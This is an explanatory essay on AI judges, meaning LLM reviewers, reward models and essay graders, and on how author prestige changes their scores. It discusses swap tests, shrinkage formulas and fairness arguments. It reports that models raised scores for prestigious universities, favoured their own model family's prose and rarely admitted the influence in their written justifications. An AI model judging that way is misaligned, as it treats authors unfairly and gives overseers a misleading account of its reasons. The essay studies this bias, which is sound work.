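# When AI judges weigh reputation against the work in front of them

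## AI judges and the ways reputation reaches them

AI judges are AI systems that score or rank work, such as research papers, school essays, computer code and the answers of other AI systems. Many also receive information about who made the work, where it came from or how it fared before, and this information can change their scores even when the work stays the same. For example, in *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked QwQ-32B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write a conference review of a machine-learning paper on predicting activity across the whole brain of a zebrafish and to rate it from 1 to 10. The model rated the paper 9 when the author line named the University of Cambridge, but rated the same text 7 when it named Savannah State University, a public university in Georgia. The review of the Savannah State version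 included the remark "I might not expect a top-tier dataset from there".

Few pairs differ that much. Among the accepted papers in the experiment, QwQ-32B gave the same rating in about two thirds of its comparisons between a highly ranked university and a lower-ranked one. The highly ranked university got the higher rating in 22.7% of them and the lower-ranked one in 9.8%. One paper received an 8 when listed under Savannah State and a 7 when listed under MIT. The university's name is a reputation cue, meaning information about a work's author, source, group or past scores that is not part of the work.

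### How AI judges arrive at a score

A language-model judge is a general language model instructed to grade. Its prompt contains the work, the criteria (the rubric) and the required answer format. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model that it is an expert evaluator and asks for its reasoning, followed by a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Other prompts show two answers and ask for the better one, or supply a reference answer to mark against. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), developers mostly use the two-answer format when they collect preferences, and single scores when the absolute number matters, as it does for a student's solution to a mathematics problem.

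The model produces a mark as it does any other text, by assigning a probability to each possible mark and usually returning the most likely one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also computed the average of the marks weighted by their probabilities, which can show the effect of a reputation cue even when the returned mark stays the same. Suppose a model puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, so that it returns a 7 and the weighted average is 7.4. If a more famous author line shifts the probabilities to 55% and 45%, the model still returns a 7, but the average rises to 7.45.

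Because the criteria sit in the prompt, one model can judge many kinds of work. However, *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that its verdicts may also depend on wording and on the order of the answers. In 2026 such judges are used at scale. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, attached one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, in a pilot described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). People make every decision, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025). The American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have added the company Refine's AI-assisted "technical verification" to their publication process, according to the company's announcement in Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026). Companies also use language-model judges to moderate content and to decide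 whether a draft needs another round of revision, according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026).

A reward model learns from past preferences and needs no written rubric. It takes a question and an answer and returns one number. It trains on pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better, and it learns to give the preferred answer the higher number (the standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model). The reward models in *RRC* (2026) learned from about 40,500 such examples. Developers then use the reward model to train another model, which writes answers, receives a number for each and gradually shifts toward answers that score well. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training language models, uses an open reward model this way for open-ended answers, which cannot be checked automatically for correctness. A single number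 means little on its own. On one of the datasets in *Rufus-Air*, preferred and rejected answers both averaged below zero, though the preferred ones averaged higher. A reward model also usually gives no reasons, so if the people who marked the pairs were swayed by who seemed to be speaking, its output would not show it.

These two kinds overlap. *QUEST* (2026) trains AI research agents with a reward that comes partly from a prompted language-model judge.

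Automated graders are the oldest kind of AI judge and are used mostly in schools. In Texas, a scoring engine reads every English-language written answer in the state's standardized tests, known as STAAR. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the procedure. The engine is trained on human-scored answers to give the mark a person would give, and the agency requires it to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. At least a quarter of the answers then go to people as a check, as do answers on the border between two marks and answers with unfamiliar vocabulary. If a person scores an answer, that score is final. The Austin Chronicle reports that engines trained on 3,000 human-scored essays still grade most of these essays in 2026. The agency told the paper that the engine is not "AI" in the way ChatGPT is, but because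 it learns from examples, its scores reflect the habits of the people who scored them.

### What the cues are and how they get in

The most familiar cue is a named author or institution, which can be one line under a title or come with much more detail. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) built a prompt with a slot for the first author's whole curriculum vitae. In another experiment, they put famous researchers' names on abstracts those researchers had not written.

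Other cues give only the type of source, such as an expert, an ordinary person, an AI system, or someone of a certain nationality. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) add a single sentence after an answer, for example that a human expert in the field wrote it or that its source is unknown.

Reputation can also reach a judge less directly, through a group average. A judge that knows a student's school or first language can base its starting expectation on how students from the same group have scored in the past. A language model may have learned such an average in training, so nobody has to supply it. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model invent CVs for fictional authors. The careers differed widely with the prestige of the university, in ways that exaggerated and sometimes reversed the real pattern.

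Unlike all of these, an earlier score of the same work concerns the work rather than its maker. Kapetanovic and colleagues study the case where a draft is judged again and the prompt still contains its previous score. Developers tend to assume that the second judgment is independent of the first, even with the earlier score in the prompt.

Reputation sometimes reaches reviewers through open policy. The American Economic Review's *Editorial Policy* provides for single-blind review, in which referees see the author's name but authors do not see the referees'. AAAI's pilot, by contrast, gave its AI reviewer only the anonymous PDF. Most routes are less obvious than an author line. File formats such as PDF carry metadata, and a filename can include a name. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) found that changing the filename alone changed the scores three current models gave.

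Even with every label removed, the writing itself can still hint at who produced it. Popov had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write 90 texts and then judge them under a neutral filename. On a ten-point scale, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts about 0.3 points higher than its general severity and the texts' general quality predicted. Google's Gemini 4 Argon added about 0.55, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked its own family down by about 0.3. It is hard to tell from the scores whether the models recognize their own family's writing or just favor or penalize a certain kind of prose. Recognition is clearer with published research. Howell and colleagues stripped the authors' names from ten recent papers, and GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model without internet access, still correctly named who wrote six of them, because earlier drafts and press coverage had put the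 titles and names into its training data. The researchers had to alter titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognized the papers.

A judge's stated reasons also rarely reveal the influence of reputation. In experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues, labels such as "human" or "LLM" changed verdicts, but the written justifications mentioned those labels in at most 2% of cases, and usually in none.

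### The swap test

The standard way to detect such an influence is a swap test, in which researchers keep the work fixed, change only the reputation cue, and compare the scores. If S(w, c) is the score of work w shown with cue c, the effect of replacing cue A with cue B is the average of S(w, B) − S(w, A) over all the works tested. When the judge chooses between two answers, researchers exchange the labels and check whether the judge switches to the other answer.

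The idea comes from studies of hiring, in which economists answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés under different names. The economists could not send one employer the same résumé twice without revealing the experiment. As Howell and colleagues point out, a language model keeps no memory between requests, so it can review one manuscript as often as the researchers like. They combined ten papers with 40 invented authors and four universities and ran each combination 50 times, which makes 80,000 reviews for each of five prompts. Repetition matters because the same request does not always return the same score. In Popov's data, single scores from Claude Sonnet 5.5 for one text under one label commonly differed from their average by half a point, which is more than many of the label effects under study.

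Most designs include a blind condition, in which the judge sees no reputation cue. This baseline is not fully neutral, because adding any name can raise the score. Popov found that a file with a person's name on it scored higher than a file with none, and Howell and colleagues found fewer recommendations to reject when any author was named. The gap between the blind score and the Harvard score therefore combines the effect of showing any name with the effect of showing Harvard's. Comparing Harvard with a less prestigious university is cleaner, because both conditions include a name. Baselines also differ between studies. Sajeva and Merialdo compare a CV against the author's name alone, but a famous name against no name.

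A university's name may signal more than prestige. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) changes a candidate's university from MIT to ones in Chile, Colombia and Ecuador, so the country changes along with the rank. The paper acknowledges this limitation and tries to fix it in a second experiment. Macharla Vasu and colleagues matched authors' names to the country of the university, so the name on the zebrafish paper changed along with the affiliation. Howell and colleagues paired universities within the same state, Harvard with Bridgewater State University and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus.

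Within these limits, the swap test is a good way to find out whether a cue changes a judge's score. The text stays the same, so a reliable difference in scores comes from the cue. The test alone cannot show that the cue made the score worse, because that depends on what the score should have been. Suppose a judge gives a paper 6 without a name and 8 with a famous one. The name made the score more accurate if a panel of careful experts would settle on 8, but less accurate if they would settle on 6. The swap test finds the same two-point difference in both cases. Sajeva and Merialdo say explicitly that they measure the consistency of scores, not their accuracy.

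Because researchers assign the names at random, a Cambridge paper in the experiment is no better on average than a Savannah State paper. Outside the experiment there may be a real difference, which could make the name a useful cue. Kapetanovic and colleagues also drew their "prior scores" at random, so the scores carried no information about quality. They mention research on human raters in which seeing earlier scores can help when individual ratings are noisy.

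Passing the swap test is also little evidence that a judge is accurate. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found no detectable effect when author names were swapped. One of its two models gave papers an average score of 7.43 with blinded authors, 7.44 with prestigious ones and 7.38 with obscure ones. Yet when a language model acting as editor used the reviews to accept or reject papers, it agreed with the real venue's decisions 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a simple rule that accepted any paper with an average review score of at least 6.

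### Judging a work and judging its maker

Whether a cue improves a score depends on whether the score is meant to measure the quality of a piece of work or the ability or trustworthiness of the person or system that made it. The two are easy to confuse, but an able researcher can write a weak paper. A score for the work's quality must come from item evidence, which is what the judge can learn from the work itself. If the score is meant to assess the maker, a record of twenty other papers is better evidence than a single paper, which is a small sample.

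The reviews that Macharla Vasu and colleagues collected show models using an author's affiliation to judge a paper. Reviewing a theoretical paper by an MIT author, QwQ-32B wrote that "maybe the work is more likely to be rigorous". In other reviews it called an affiliation a good sign, wrote that it should focus on the content, and still scored the paper higher than the same paper attributed to a lower-ranked university. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite flagged an affiliation with the University of Lagos for "potential resource constraints", which is a guess about the authors' circumstances rather than a finding about the paper.

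Who made a work is sometimes relevant to judging it. A reader cannot tell from a paper alone whether the authors ran the experiment as described, and a record of honest results is some evidence that they did. But a judge can assess many other qualities directly from the text. Sajeva and Merialdo, for example, asked their models to rate an abstract's grammar and spelling, among other things, and a CV is no better evidence of a text's spelling than the text itself. How much a prior (what the judge expects before reading) can add therefore depends on how much the judge cannot learn from the work.

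Institutions also blur the difference between judging a piece of work and judging the person who made it. The Texas tests mark essays, but their purpose is to measure how far a student has learned what the state requires. Admissions officers openly judge the person, while journals, at least officially, judge the manuscript.

Three views of the influence of reputation follow from this. The first is that reputation makes scores more accurate, because any single work is noisy evidence and a judge who leans toward what is known of its source (statisticians call one form of this shrinkage) will make smaller errors on average. The second is that every work should be judged on its own content, even if considering the author's record would reduce the average error. The third is that AI judges should be compared with the human judges they would assist or replace, rather than with a perfectly impartial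 judge. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes this comparison with humans for the quality of reviews.

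## The case that reputation makes scores more accurate

A single performance is a noisy sign of what a person can do, since even a student who knows the material may misread a question. An estimate of a student's ability can draw on both the test score and what students from the same school usually score. Novick, Jackson and colleagues (1971), in *Applications of Bayesian Methods to the Prediction of Educational Performance*, imagine a student who answers two questions from the mathematics part of the ACT, an American college admission test, and gets both wrong. Projected to the whole test, those answers give a score of 10, but the average at the student's school is 25. The best guess at the student's ability would be 10 from the test alone, 25 from the school average alone, and somewhere in between from both.

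In 1927 the psychologist Truman Kelley gave a formula for where:

estimate = reliability × own score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

Reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than noise. Novick and colleagues put it at perhaps 0.30 for two mathematics questions, which gives an estimate of 20.5, much closer to the school's average than to the student's score of 10. If the same score came from four questions, with a reliability of about 0.45, the estimate would be 18.25, and if it came from the full test, with a reliability of about 0.90, the estimate would be 11.5.

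The case for letting reputation influence an AI judge is that the judge faces the same problem, with the paper or essay in place of the test and the author's record or university in place of the school.

### Why the formula reduces error

Psychometricians, who study the measurement of ability, treat a score as a true score plus an error. The true score is the average a person would get over many repetitions of the test. Errors average zero and are unrelated to the true score. If V is the variance of true scores within a group (their average squared distance from the group's mean) and N is the variance of the errors, reliability is V / (V + N).

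Suppose a judge gives weight w to a person's own score and 1 − w to the group mean. The estimate picks up a fraction w of the error in the score, and it misses a fraction 1 − w of the person's true distance from the group mean. Its average squared error is therefore

w² × N + (1 − w)² × V

A judge who uses only the score (w = 1) has an average squared error of N, and one who uses only the group mean (w = 0) has an average squared error of V. The error is smallest when w × N = (1 − w) × V, which makes w equal to V / (V + N), the reliability. At that weight, the average squared error is reliability × N. With a reliability of 0.6, this is 40% lower than the error from using the score alone.

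Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, calls this smaller error perhaps the most frequently cited reason for adjusting scores in this way. However, the adjusted estimates are biased. They tend to be too low for people whose true score is above their group's mean and too high for people whose true score is below it. They are still closer to the truth on average, because the noise they remove outweighs the bias they add.

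Brennan also notes that if a judge pulls everyone's score toward the same mean, the ranking stays the same. A conference that accepts the top fifth of its submissions would accept the same papers. The ranking can change only when the judge pulls different groups toward different means, so in a competition for places, the adjustment affects who gets in only through the differences between those means.

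The formula also keeps scores calibrated within each group, which means that people in a group who receive a given estimate have that true score on average. This holds exactly if the average true score rises in a straight line with the observed score, as it does when true scores and errors both follow bell curves. Machine learning often produces calibration even when it isn't an explicit goal. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that a system trained only to minimize its average prediction error will be close to calibrated for each group if its error is close to the lowest possible for a predictor that also knows the group. But calibration alone is a weak guarantee. As Liu and colleagues point out, a system that gives everyone their group's average is also calibrated. An AI judge could therefore be calibrated without reading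 any papers, by giving each one the average true score for its university.

### Two people who score 70

Take two people who both score 70 on a test with a reliability of 0.6. One belongs to a group that averages 75 and the other to a group that averages 55. Their estimates are

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 75 = 72

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 55 = 64

With a pass mark of 68, the first person passes and the second fails, although they performed identically. In effect, the first group needs about 63.3 on the test itself to pass, and the second group needs about 76.7.

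A defender of the formula would answer that the two 70s are different evidence. A score of 70 is more often the result of luck in a group centered on 55 than in a group centered on 75. If everyone from the lower group who scored 70 took the test again, they would average about 64. A judge who reported 70 for all of them would be too high by about six points on average.

If the test's reliability rises to 0.95, the estimates become 70.25 and 69.25, and both people pass. The gap between the two effective pass marks shrinks from 13 points to one.

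How much accuracy the group adds also depends on what the judge could do without it. A judge who does not know anyone's group can still pull every score toward the overall mean, which is 65 if the groups are of equal size. Suppose the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 10 (their typical distance from the group's mean). The average squared errors are then:

| What the judge reports | Reliability 0.6 | Reliability 0.95 |
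|---|---|---|
| The raw score | 40 | 5 |
| The score pulled toward the overall mean | 32 | 4.88 |
| The score pulled toward the group's own mean | 24 | 4.75 |

At a reliability of 0.6, knowing the group cuts the squared error by a quarter compared with the best a judge can do without it. At 0.95, the reduction is less than 3%. The weight on reputation should therefore fall as the evidence about the item improves, and with good enough evidence, reputation adds hardly any accuracy.

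Novick and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They predicted students' first-semester grades at 22 American junior colleges from the four ACT scores, using the statistician Dennis Lindley's extension of Kelley's idea. Each college had its own prediction equation, and the method pulled the numbers in each equation toward the average of all 22. The researchers fitted the equations on students from 1968 and tested them on those from 1969. When they used only a quarter of the 1968 students, between 26 and 184 per college, the method lowered the squared error at every college, by 9.7% on average. When they used all the students, the gain was only about 1%. The method adjusted equations rather than individual people's marks, and the researchers had deliberately chosen colleges that resembled one another. Still, the study shows that information about a group helps most when there is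 little information about the individual case.

### The employer's version

Economists reached the same formula by asking how an employer with no prejudice might still treat applicants differently. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) compares the employer to a traveler in a strange town who always eats outside the hotel. This rule is rational if the traveler believes the hotel's restaurant is worse at least half the time and checking every restaurant isn't worth the effort, even though the hotel's will sometimes be better. An employer can use race or sex in the same way if they believe one group is less qualified on average and find it expensive to learn more about each applicant. In Phelps's model, the employer predicts an applicant's qualification by combining the applicant's group with a test score, which equals the qualification plus an error.

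Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restate the model with Kelley's formula and consider whether the result should be called discrimination. In their view, an employer who pays each worker according to the best available prediction does not discriminate in the economic sense, since each group's average pay matches its average productivity. If one group is more productive on average, equal pay for equal test scores would underpay that group. Yet they find it "profoundly disturbing" that, of two equally able workers, the one from the lower-scoring group can expect less pay. They conclude that such theories probably do not explain most discrimination in the labor market.

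Phelps did not offer the theory as an excuse for discrimination. He wrote that he did not know whether most discrimination was statistical, and added that it "is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical". The theory supports a claim about accuracy, which someone can accept while still objecting to the practice.

Phelps's argument also depends on how expensive it is to get more evidence. An employer in 1972 could not cheaply interview each applicant ten more times, but an AI judge can often cheaply reread a paper ten times. Averaging the readings reduces the noise between them, but it doesn't correct mistakes the model makes every time or supply facts the paper leaves out. When more evidence is affordable, gathering it is usually a better way to handle a noisy score than relying on group membership. In the selection model in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021),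 better information about applicants raised the share of able people accepted from the lower-scoring group and left the share from the other group roughly unchanged.

### When the source is real evidence

Rereading a paper cannot supply information that it leaves out. Phelps describes race and sex as a "proxy for relevant data not sampled", and a research paper omits much relevant data. A reviewer of the zebrafish paper that QwQ-32B rated could read how well the method predicted brain activity, but could not watch the recordings or learn whether the authors had tried forty versions of the method and reported the best one. On such points the reviewer has only the authors' testimony, and it is reasonable to trust testimony more or less depending on who gives it. QwQ-32B's remark that it might not expect a top-tier dataset from Savannah State was at least a guess about something it could not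 inspect.

It was a poor guess, though, because a university's name is weak evidence of how one team kept its records. A history of retractions, or of results that other laboratories had reproduced, would be much better evidence. The case for reputation is therefore stronger for a specific record of honesty or care than for general prestige.

A mathematical proof that a judge can check in full is at the other extreme. If a proof checker (a program that verifies every step) accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions no matter who wrote the proof. The proof has a reliability of 1 as evidence of correctness, so the formula gives the author's name no weight. The same holds for a short program that someone has verified for every possible input. Most software falls in between because tests cover only some inputs, so a reviewer of a large contribution has some reason to care whether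 the contributor once hid malicious code in another project.

A research paper contains logic, which a judge can check, and data, which it often can't. Reputation should therefore have close to zero weight in scoring the logic, but perhaps substantial weight in scoring the data. If a judge returns only one overall mark from 1 to 10, readers can't tell whether it weighed reputation differently for each, and a famous name may raise its opinion of an argument it could have checked.

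### What the argument needs

All these calculations assume that the judge is right about the group's mean. Aigner and Cain defend this assumption by arguing that an employer who underrates a group should lose out to competitors who judge it correctly. The economist Elaine McCrate disagrees, arguing that inefficient stereotypes about honesty and work ethic persist for many reasons. Competition is an even weaker check on an AI judge, because a conference does not go out of business when its reviewing model underrates a university.

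Mistakes about the mean also make scores less accurate. Suppose, in the example above with a reliability of 0.6, the judge's estimates of the group averages are 85 and 45 when the true averages are 75 and 55. These estimates put the groups in the right order but double the gap between them. The judge's average squared error rises from 24 to 40, which is no better than the raw scores and worse than the 32 that a judge can reach without information about the groups. This kind of exaggeration is a realistic worry, because Howell and colleagues found that a model invented careers that overstated the differences between universities.

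Defenders can reply that group means are measurable. Onuchic's survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) explains that if a judge's beliefs about a group are correct, its estimates for the group's members must average out to the group's true mean. Anyone with a trusted measure of quality for a sample of each group's work could compare the judge's average with the measured one and correct the judge. Such a measure may exist for a school test, where students can take a longer test. It is harder to find for research, because citations and prizes themselves depend partly on reputation.

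Earlier judgments can also produce a group mean that is correct. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) describes models, following the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which an employer believes that nobody in a certain group is skilled. Members of the group then have no reason to train for jobs they will never get, and the employer's belief comes true. Something similar could happen to a university whose papers AI reviewers mark down, if the rejections cost it funding and good students. The formula would remain accurate at every step, so the argument about accuracy would still hold, but that argument treats the group means as fixed and leaves out how the scores may change them.

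It is also unclear which group's mean to use. Brennan observes that, in theory, a person has as many adjusted scores as groups they belong to. An author has a university, a country, a field and a career stage, and each may give a different estimate. The best answer is to use the narrowest group with enough data, ideally the author's own earlier papers. A narrower group makes the prior more relevant but also gives it more weight. In the example with a reliability of 0.6, true scores within a group have a variance of 60 and errors a variance of 40. If the true quality of one author's papers has a variance of, say, only 20, the weight on the new paper drops from 0.6 to 20 / (20 + 40), or one third. That is right for an author's typical paper, but it makes the judge more likely to miss an exceptional one. For a newcomer with no earlier papers, the judge has to use a broader group.

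A judge has to know how reliable its own reading is, as well as the group's mean. If it keeps giving a weight of 0.6 to the work and 0.4 to the group after its reading has improved to a reliability of 0.95, its average squared error is 17, compared with 5 if it ignored the group and reported raw scores. In general, the formula is more accurate than raw scores only if the weight on the work is greater than twice the reliability minus one. That threshold is 0.2 at a reliability of 0.6 but 0.9 at a reliability of 0.95, so a judge that reads better has less room for error about how far to trust reputation. Only experiments can show whether AI judges adjust the weight as their reading improves.

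Reliability may also differ between groups. Aigner and Cain cite evidence that the SAT, another American admission test, predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white ones. *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (2022) shows more generally that this kind of statistical discrimination arises precisely from differences in how much a group's observable traits reveal about skill. The groups need not differ in ability. Suppose two groups of authors both average 60, but a judge's scores have a reliability of 0.9 for one group and 0.5 for the other, perhaps because the second group writes in a less familiar style. A paper that scores 80 is estimated at 78 in the first group and 70 in the second. If the conference accepts papers from 75 upward, strong papers from the second group will rarely get in.

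Aigner and Cain's discussion implies that the remedy is to improve the test for the group it measures badly, for example by giving foreign workers a version in their own language. An AI judge's developers would first have to discover the problem. Repeated scoring alone will not reveal it, because a model that misreads an unfamiliar style in the same way each time will give almost identical scores. To learn how reliable the scores are, the developers would have to compare them with careful expert judgments, separately for each group.

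A judge can also make the mistake of counting the same cue twice. Kelley's formula starts from a raw score that contains only the person's performance plus noise. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* instead analyzes a score that is already the best estimate of ability. A rational decision-maker gains nothing by adding the person's group to such a score, and doing so moves the estimate too far toward the group average. In the example with a reliability of 0.6, a second adjustment turns 72 and 64 into 73.2 and 60.4. The average squared error rises from 24 to almost 30, which removes most of the advantage over a judge who does not know the groups.

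AI judging offers many chances to count reputation twice. A model that reads the author line may raise its mark because of the university, and an editor who sees both the mark and the university may then raise it again. An automated grader trained on human marks can repeat the markers' habits even before anyone adds information about the student. To avoid double counting, reputation should be added at only one stage, with a known weight. Even people who want reputation to count should therefore want the AI judge to read blind, so that they know what went into its score.

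Finally, the argument applies only when the judge is estimating something that cannot be determined from the work alone. Kelley's formula estimates a true score, which is a fact about the person. For a teacher who asks how good one essay is, the student's earlier essays are at most indirect evidence. Brennan distinguishes the error of a measurement from the error of a prediction, and doubts that adjusted scores should be preferred just because the second error is smaller.

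A supporter of the formula can answer that judges misread essays too. If a judge's reading of an essay is noisy, knowing how good the author's essays usually are will reduce the average error, even when the essay is the only thing that matters. This is statistically sound, but it justifies only as much weight on reputation as the noise requires, and that weight shrinks as the judge improves.

The reply does not apply where the performance decides the result. *The Contestant Perspective on Taking Tests* (Dorans, 2012) distinguishes between seeing test takers as learners, examinees and contestants. For a contestant, the score is closer to a result than to evidence of something else. Race officials do not move a runner's time toward the average of the runner's club, although the adjusted time might better predict the next race. A prize for the best paper of the year is a contest in this sense.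 A grant for future work is closer to a prediction, so there is a much stronger case for considering the applicant's record.

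## The case for judging the work alone

Kelley's formula lowers the average error, but the remaining errors fall much more heavily on some people than on others. In the earlier example, two groups average 75 and 55 on a test with a reliability of 0.6, and the pass mark is 68. If one person in each group has a true score of 72, both ought to pass. A judge who pulls scores toward each group's mean will pass the person from the higher group about 91% of the time and the person from the lower group about 23% of the time. A judge who uses raw scores will pass either of them about 74% of the time.

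The person from the group with the lower mean has a complaint even if the judge knows both means exactly and makes fewer mistakes overall than a judge who uses raw scores. The complaint appeals to individual desert, a person's claim to be judged by what they did and not by their group's record. Philosophers have often examined such complaints through legal cases, because courts are reluctant to hold anyone liable on statistics alone.

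### Buses, gatecrashers and grades

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two lawsuits over harm caused by a bus. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as the Blue Bus Company's. In the other, nobody saw whose bus it was, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. The chance of a mistake is the same, yet courts readily rely on the witness and typically won't find the company liable based on its market share. Relying on statistics is even more uncomfortable in a criminal case. Suppose a thousand people attend an event at a stadium, and only ten of them bought tickets. John was there, so the chance that he sneaked in is 99%. Convicting him on that statistic alone seems wrong, although a videotape with the same chance of error would seem good enough.

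Grading can produce a similar pair of cases. Suppose 70% of the essays from one school deserve to fail, and a grader fails one without reading it. Another grader, who correctly judges 70% of the essays from a school where half deserve to fail, reads one of them and fails it. Each grader has a 30% chance of being wrong, but only the first student can complain that nobody read the essay.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that what that student's case lacks is a causal connection. In her example, a taxi runs Mrs. Smith off the road at night in a town where Red Cab operates six of every ten cabs. If a witness reported that the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain the report. The share of red cabs in town has no such connection to the accident. Thomson calls the witness's report individualized evidence and compares it to a guarantee, though a fallible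 one. A jury that relies only on the share of red cabs may reach a true verdict, but only by luck.

Thomson is concerned with what a jury does to a defendant by declaring him guilty. Jurors who decide by flipping a coin treat him unjustly even if he did commit the crime. She thinks there is a similar, if less extreme, injustice in convicting a man of murder because he fired 95 of the 100 pellets that might have killed the victim. She does not argue that individualized evidence makes a verdict more likely to be true, and she accepts that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics.

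An essay is individualized evidence in Thomson's sense, because what the student understood helps explain what the student wrote. The student's understanding does not explain the school's average in that way. Some facts about an author's background can also pass Thomson's test, because she counts facts that would explain an event in advance, such as a drunken party that Red Cab gave its drivers on the evening of the accident. A laboratory's rule that two people must check every measurement could similarly help explain why a dataset is sound, but the bare fact that most of a university's papers are good explains nothing about the paper under review.

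Enoch and colleagues prefer a test that does not depend on causes. They call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If another company's bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still own 70% of the buses. Similarly, a grade is sensitive if it would have been lower had the essay been worse. Testing for sensitivity therefore means changing the work while keeping the cue fixed, the reverse of the swap test.

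A mark that a grader gives without reading is completely insensitive to the quality of the work. Marks from Kelley's formula are partly sensitive to it. An essay that is 10 points worse gets an estimate 6 points lower at a reliability of 0.6, but only 3 points lower at 0.3. A pass mark can hide even this difference. In the example with a pass mark of 68, the person from the higher group who scored 70 would also have passed with a score of 64.

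Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose which of two criminal court systems their children will live under, one whose verdicts rest on the better kind of evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second, more accurate system, and they regard the opposite choice as fetishizing knowledge. If they are right, a grading method's insensitivity alone is a poor reason to accept less accurate grades.

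The thought experiment is less persuasive for grades because parents usually know which school their child attends. Parents who did not know would have good reason to choose the judge with the fewest errors. But parents whose child is the person from the lower group with a true score of 72 are choosing between a 23% and a 74% chance of a pass. Enoch and colleagues also leave open whether blame requires sensitive evidence even if legal findings do not. A failing grade is a little like blame when it is given to tell a student that the work was poor, but it is closer to a forecast when a college uses it to guess who will cope with a course.

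### The reply that all evidence generalizes

Beeghly's *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018) quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who thinks the objection to statistically sound generalizations "may not even be plausible". One argument for this view is that everyone relies on generalizations all the time, even when trusting individualized evidence. About thirty of every hundred buses that the witness identifies as Blue Bus buses belong to someone else. Believing her means placing her report in a class of reports that are mostly right, much as one might place the bus in a class of buses that are mostly blue. Similarly, a mathematics teacher takes a correct answer as a sign of understanding because students who do not understand usually get the answer wrong.

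Thomson allows that all evidence may ultimately be statistical but does not think this hurts her case. Statistics can support, strongly or weakly, the belief that a cab's color caused the witness's report, so a jury can be more or less sure that it has the right sort of evidence. She even counts some statistics as individualized. If the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the rejection of a particular applicant. The figures about the witness are likewise useful because they measure how well her reports follow the facts, which the market share does not.

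Mistakes also call for different reactions, as Enoch and colleagues point out. If a court relies on the market share and turns out to be wrong, there is little to explain, because everyone knew that about 30% of such findings would be wrong. But if the witness turns out to be wrong, people want to know what happened. The same difference affects appeals. A student can point to a paragraph that the grader misread, but one who lost marks because of the school's average has nothing in the essay to point to, and the average may be correct.

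Schauer's defense of generalization also has limits. According to Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad*, he sees nothing wrong with trusting a retired judge's investment advice over a used-car salesman's, but he objects to generalizations that rest on bad or insufficient data. His defense would therefore not cover an AI judge that exaggerates the differences between universities.

Still, Schauer's side is right that nobody can read a paper without generalizing, so "judge the work alone" cannot mean "use no statistics". Anyone defending the rule has to say which generalizations a judge may use, and why a generalization about arguments or prose is acceptable when one about universities is not.

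### Group information, or group information in place of the work

Beeghly offers a counterexample to one possible reason for judging the work alone, that judging people by their group is wrong in itself. A five-year-old loses her mother in a grocery store and looks for help from someone in what looks like a store uniform. She is judging a stranger by apparent group membership, and it is hard to see whom she wrongs.

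The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a different account in 2011, which Beeghly quotes. He argued that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. This nearly reverses the original complaint. If a student's school average is relevant, a grader who ignores either the average or the essay fails to treat the student as an individual.

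Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, agrees that the requirement does not forbid generalization, but he derives it from respect for autonomy. People partly shape their own lives and characters, so anyone judging them must give reasonable weight to evidence of their choices. He adds that predictions about a person's choices must not disparage the person's ability to make them. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), he compares ignoring those choices to judging an artwork while disregarding everything the artist did to the raw materials. A judge who relies on an author's university and ignores the paper makes much the same mistake about the author.

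On Eidelson's account, however, respect never requires a judge to leave out a true and relevant fact, and it sometimes requires the judge to include facts about a group. His example is a graduate admissions committee that treats mentorship by professors as a sign of initiative. Professors respond more readily to white men who seek such relationships, so the same record of mentorship suggests more initiative in other applicants. A reviewer assessing a researcher could similarly infer more ability from the same paper if the researcher had little equipment. But the lack of equipment does not make the paper any better, so it belongs in an assessment of the researcher and not in a score for the paper.

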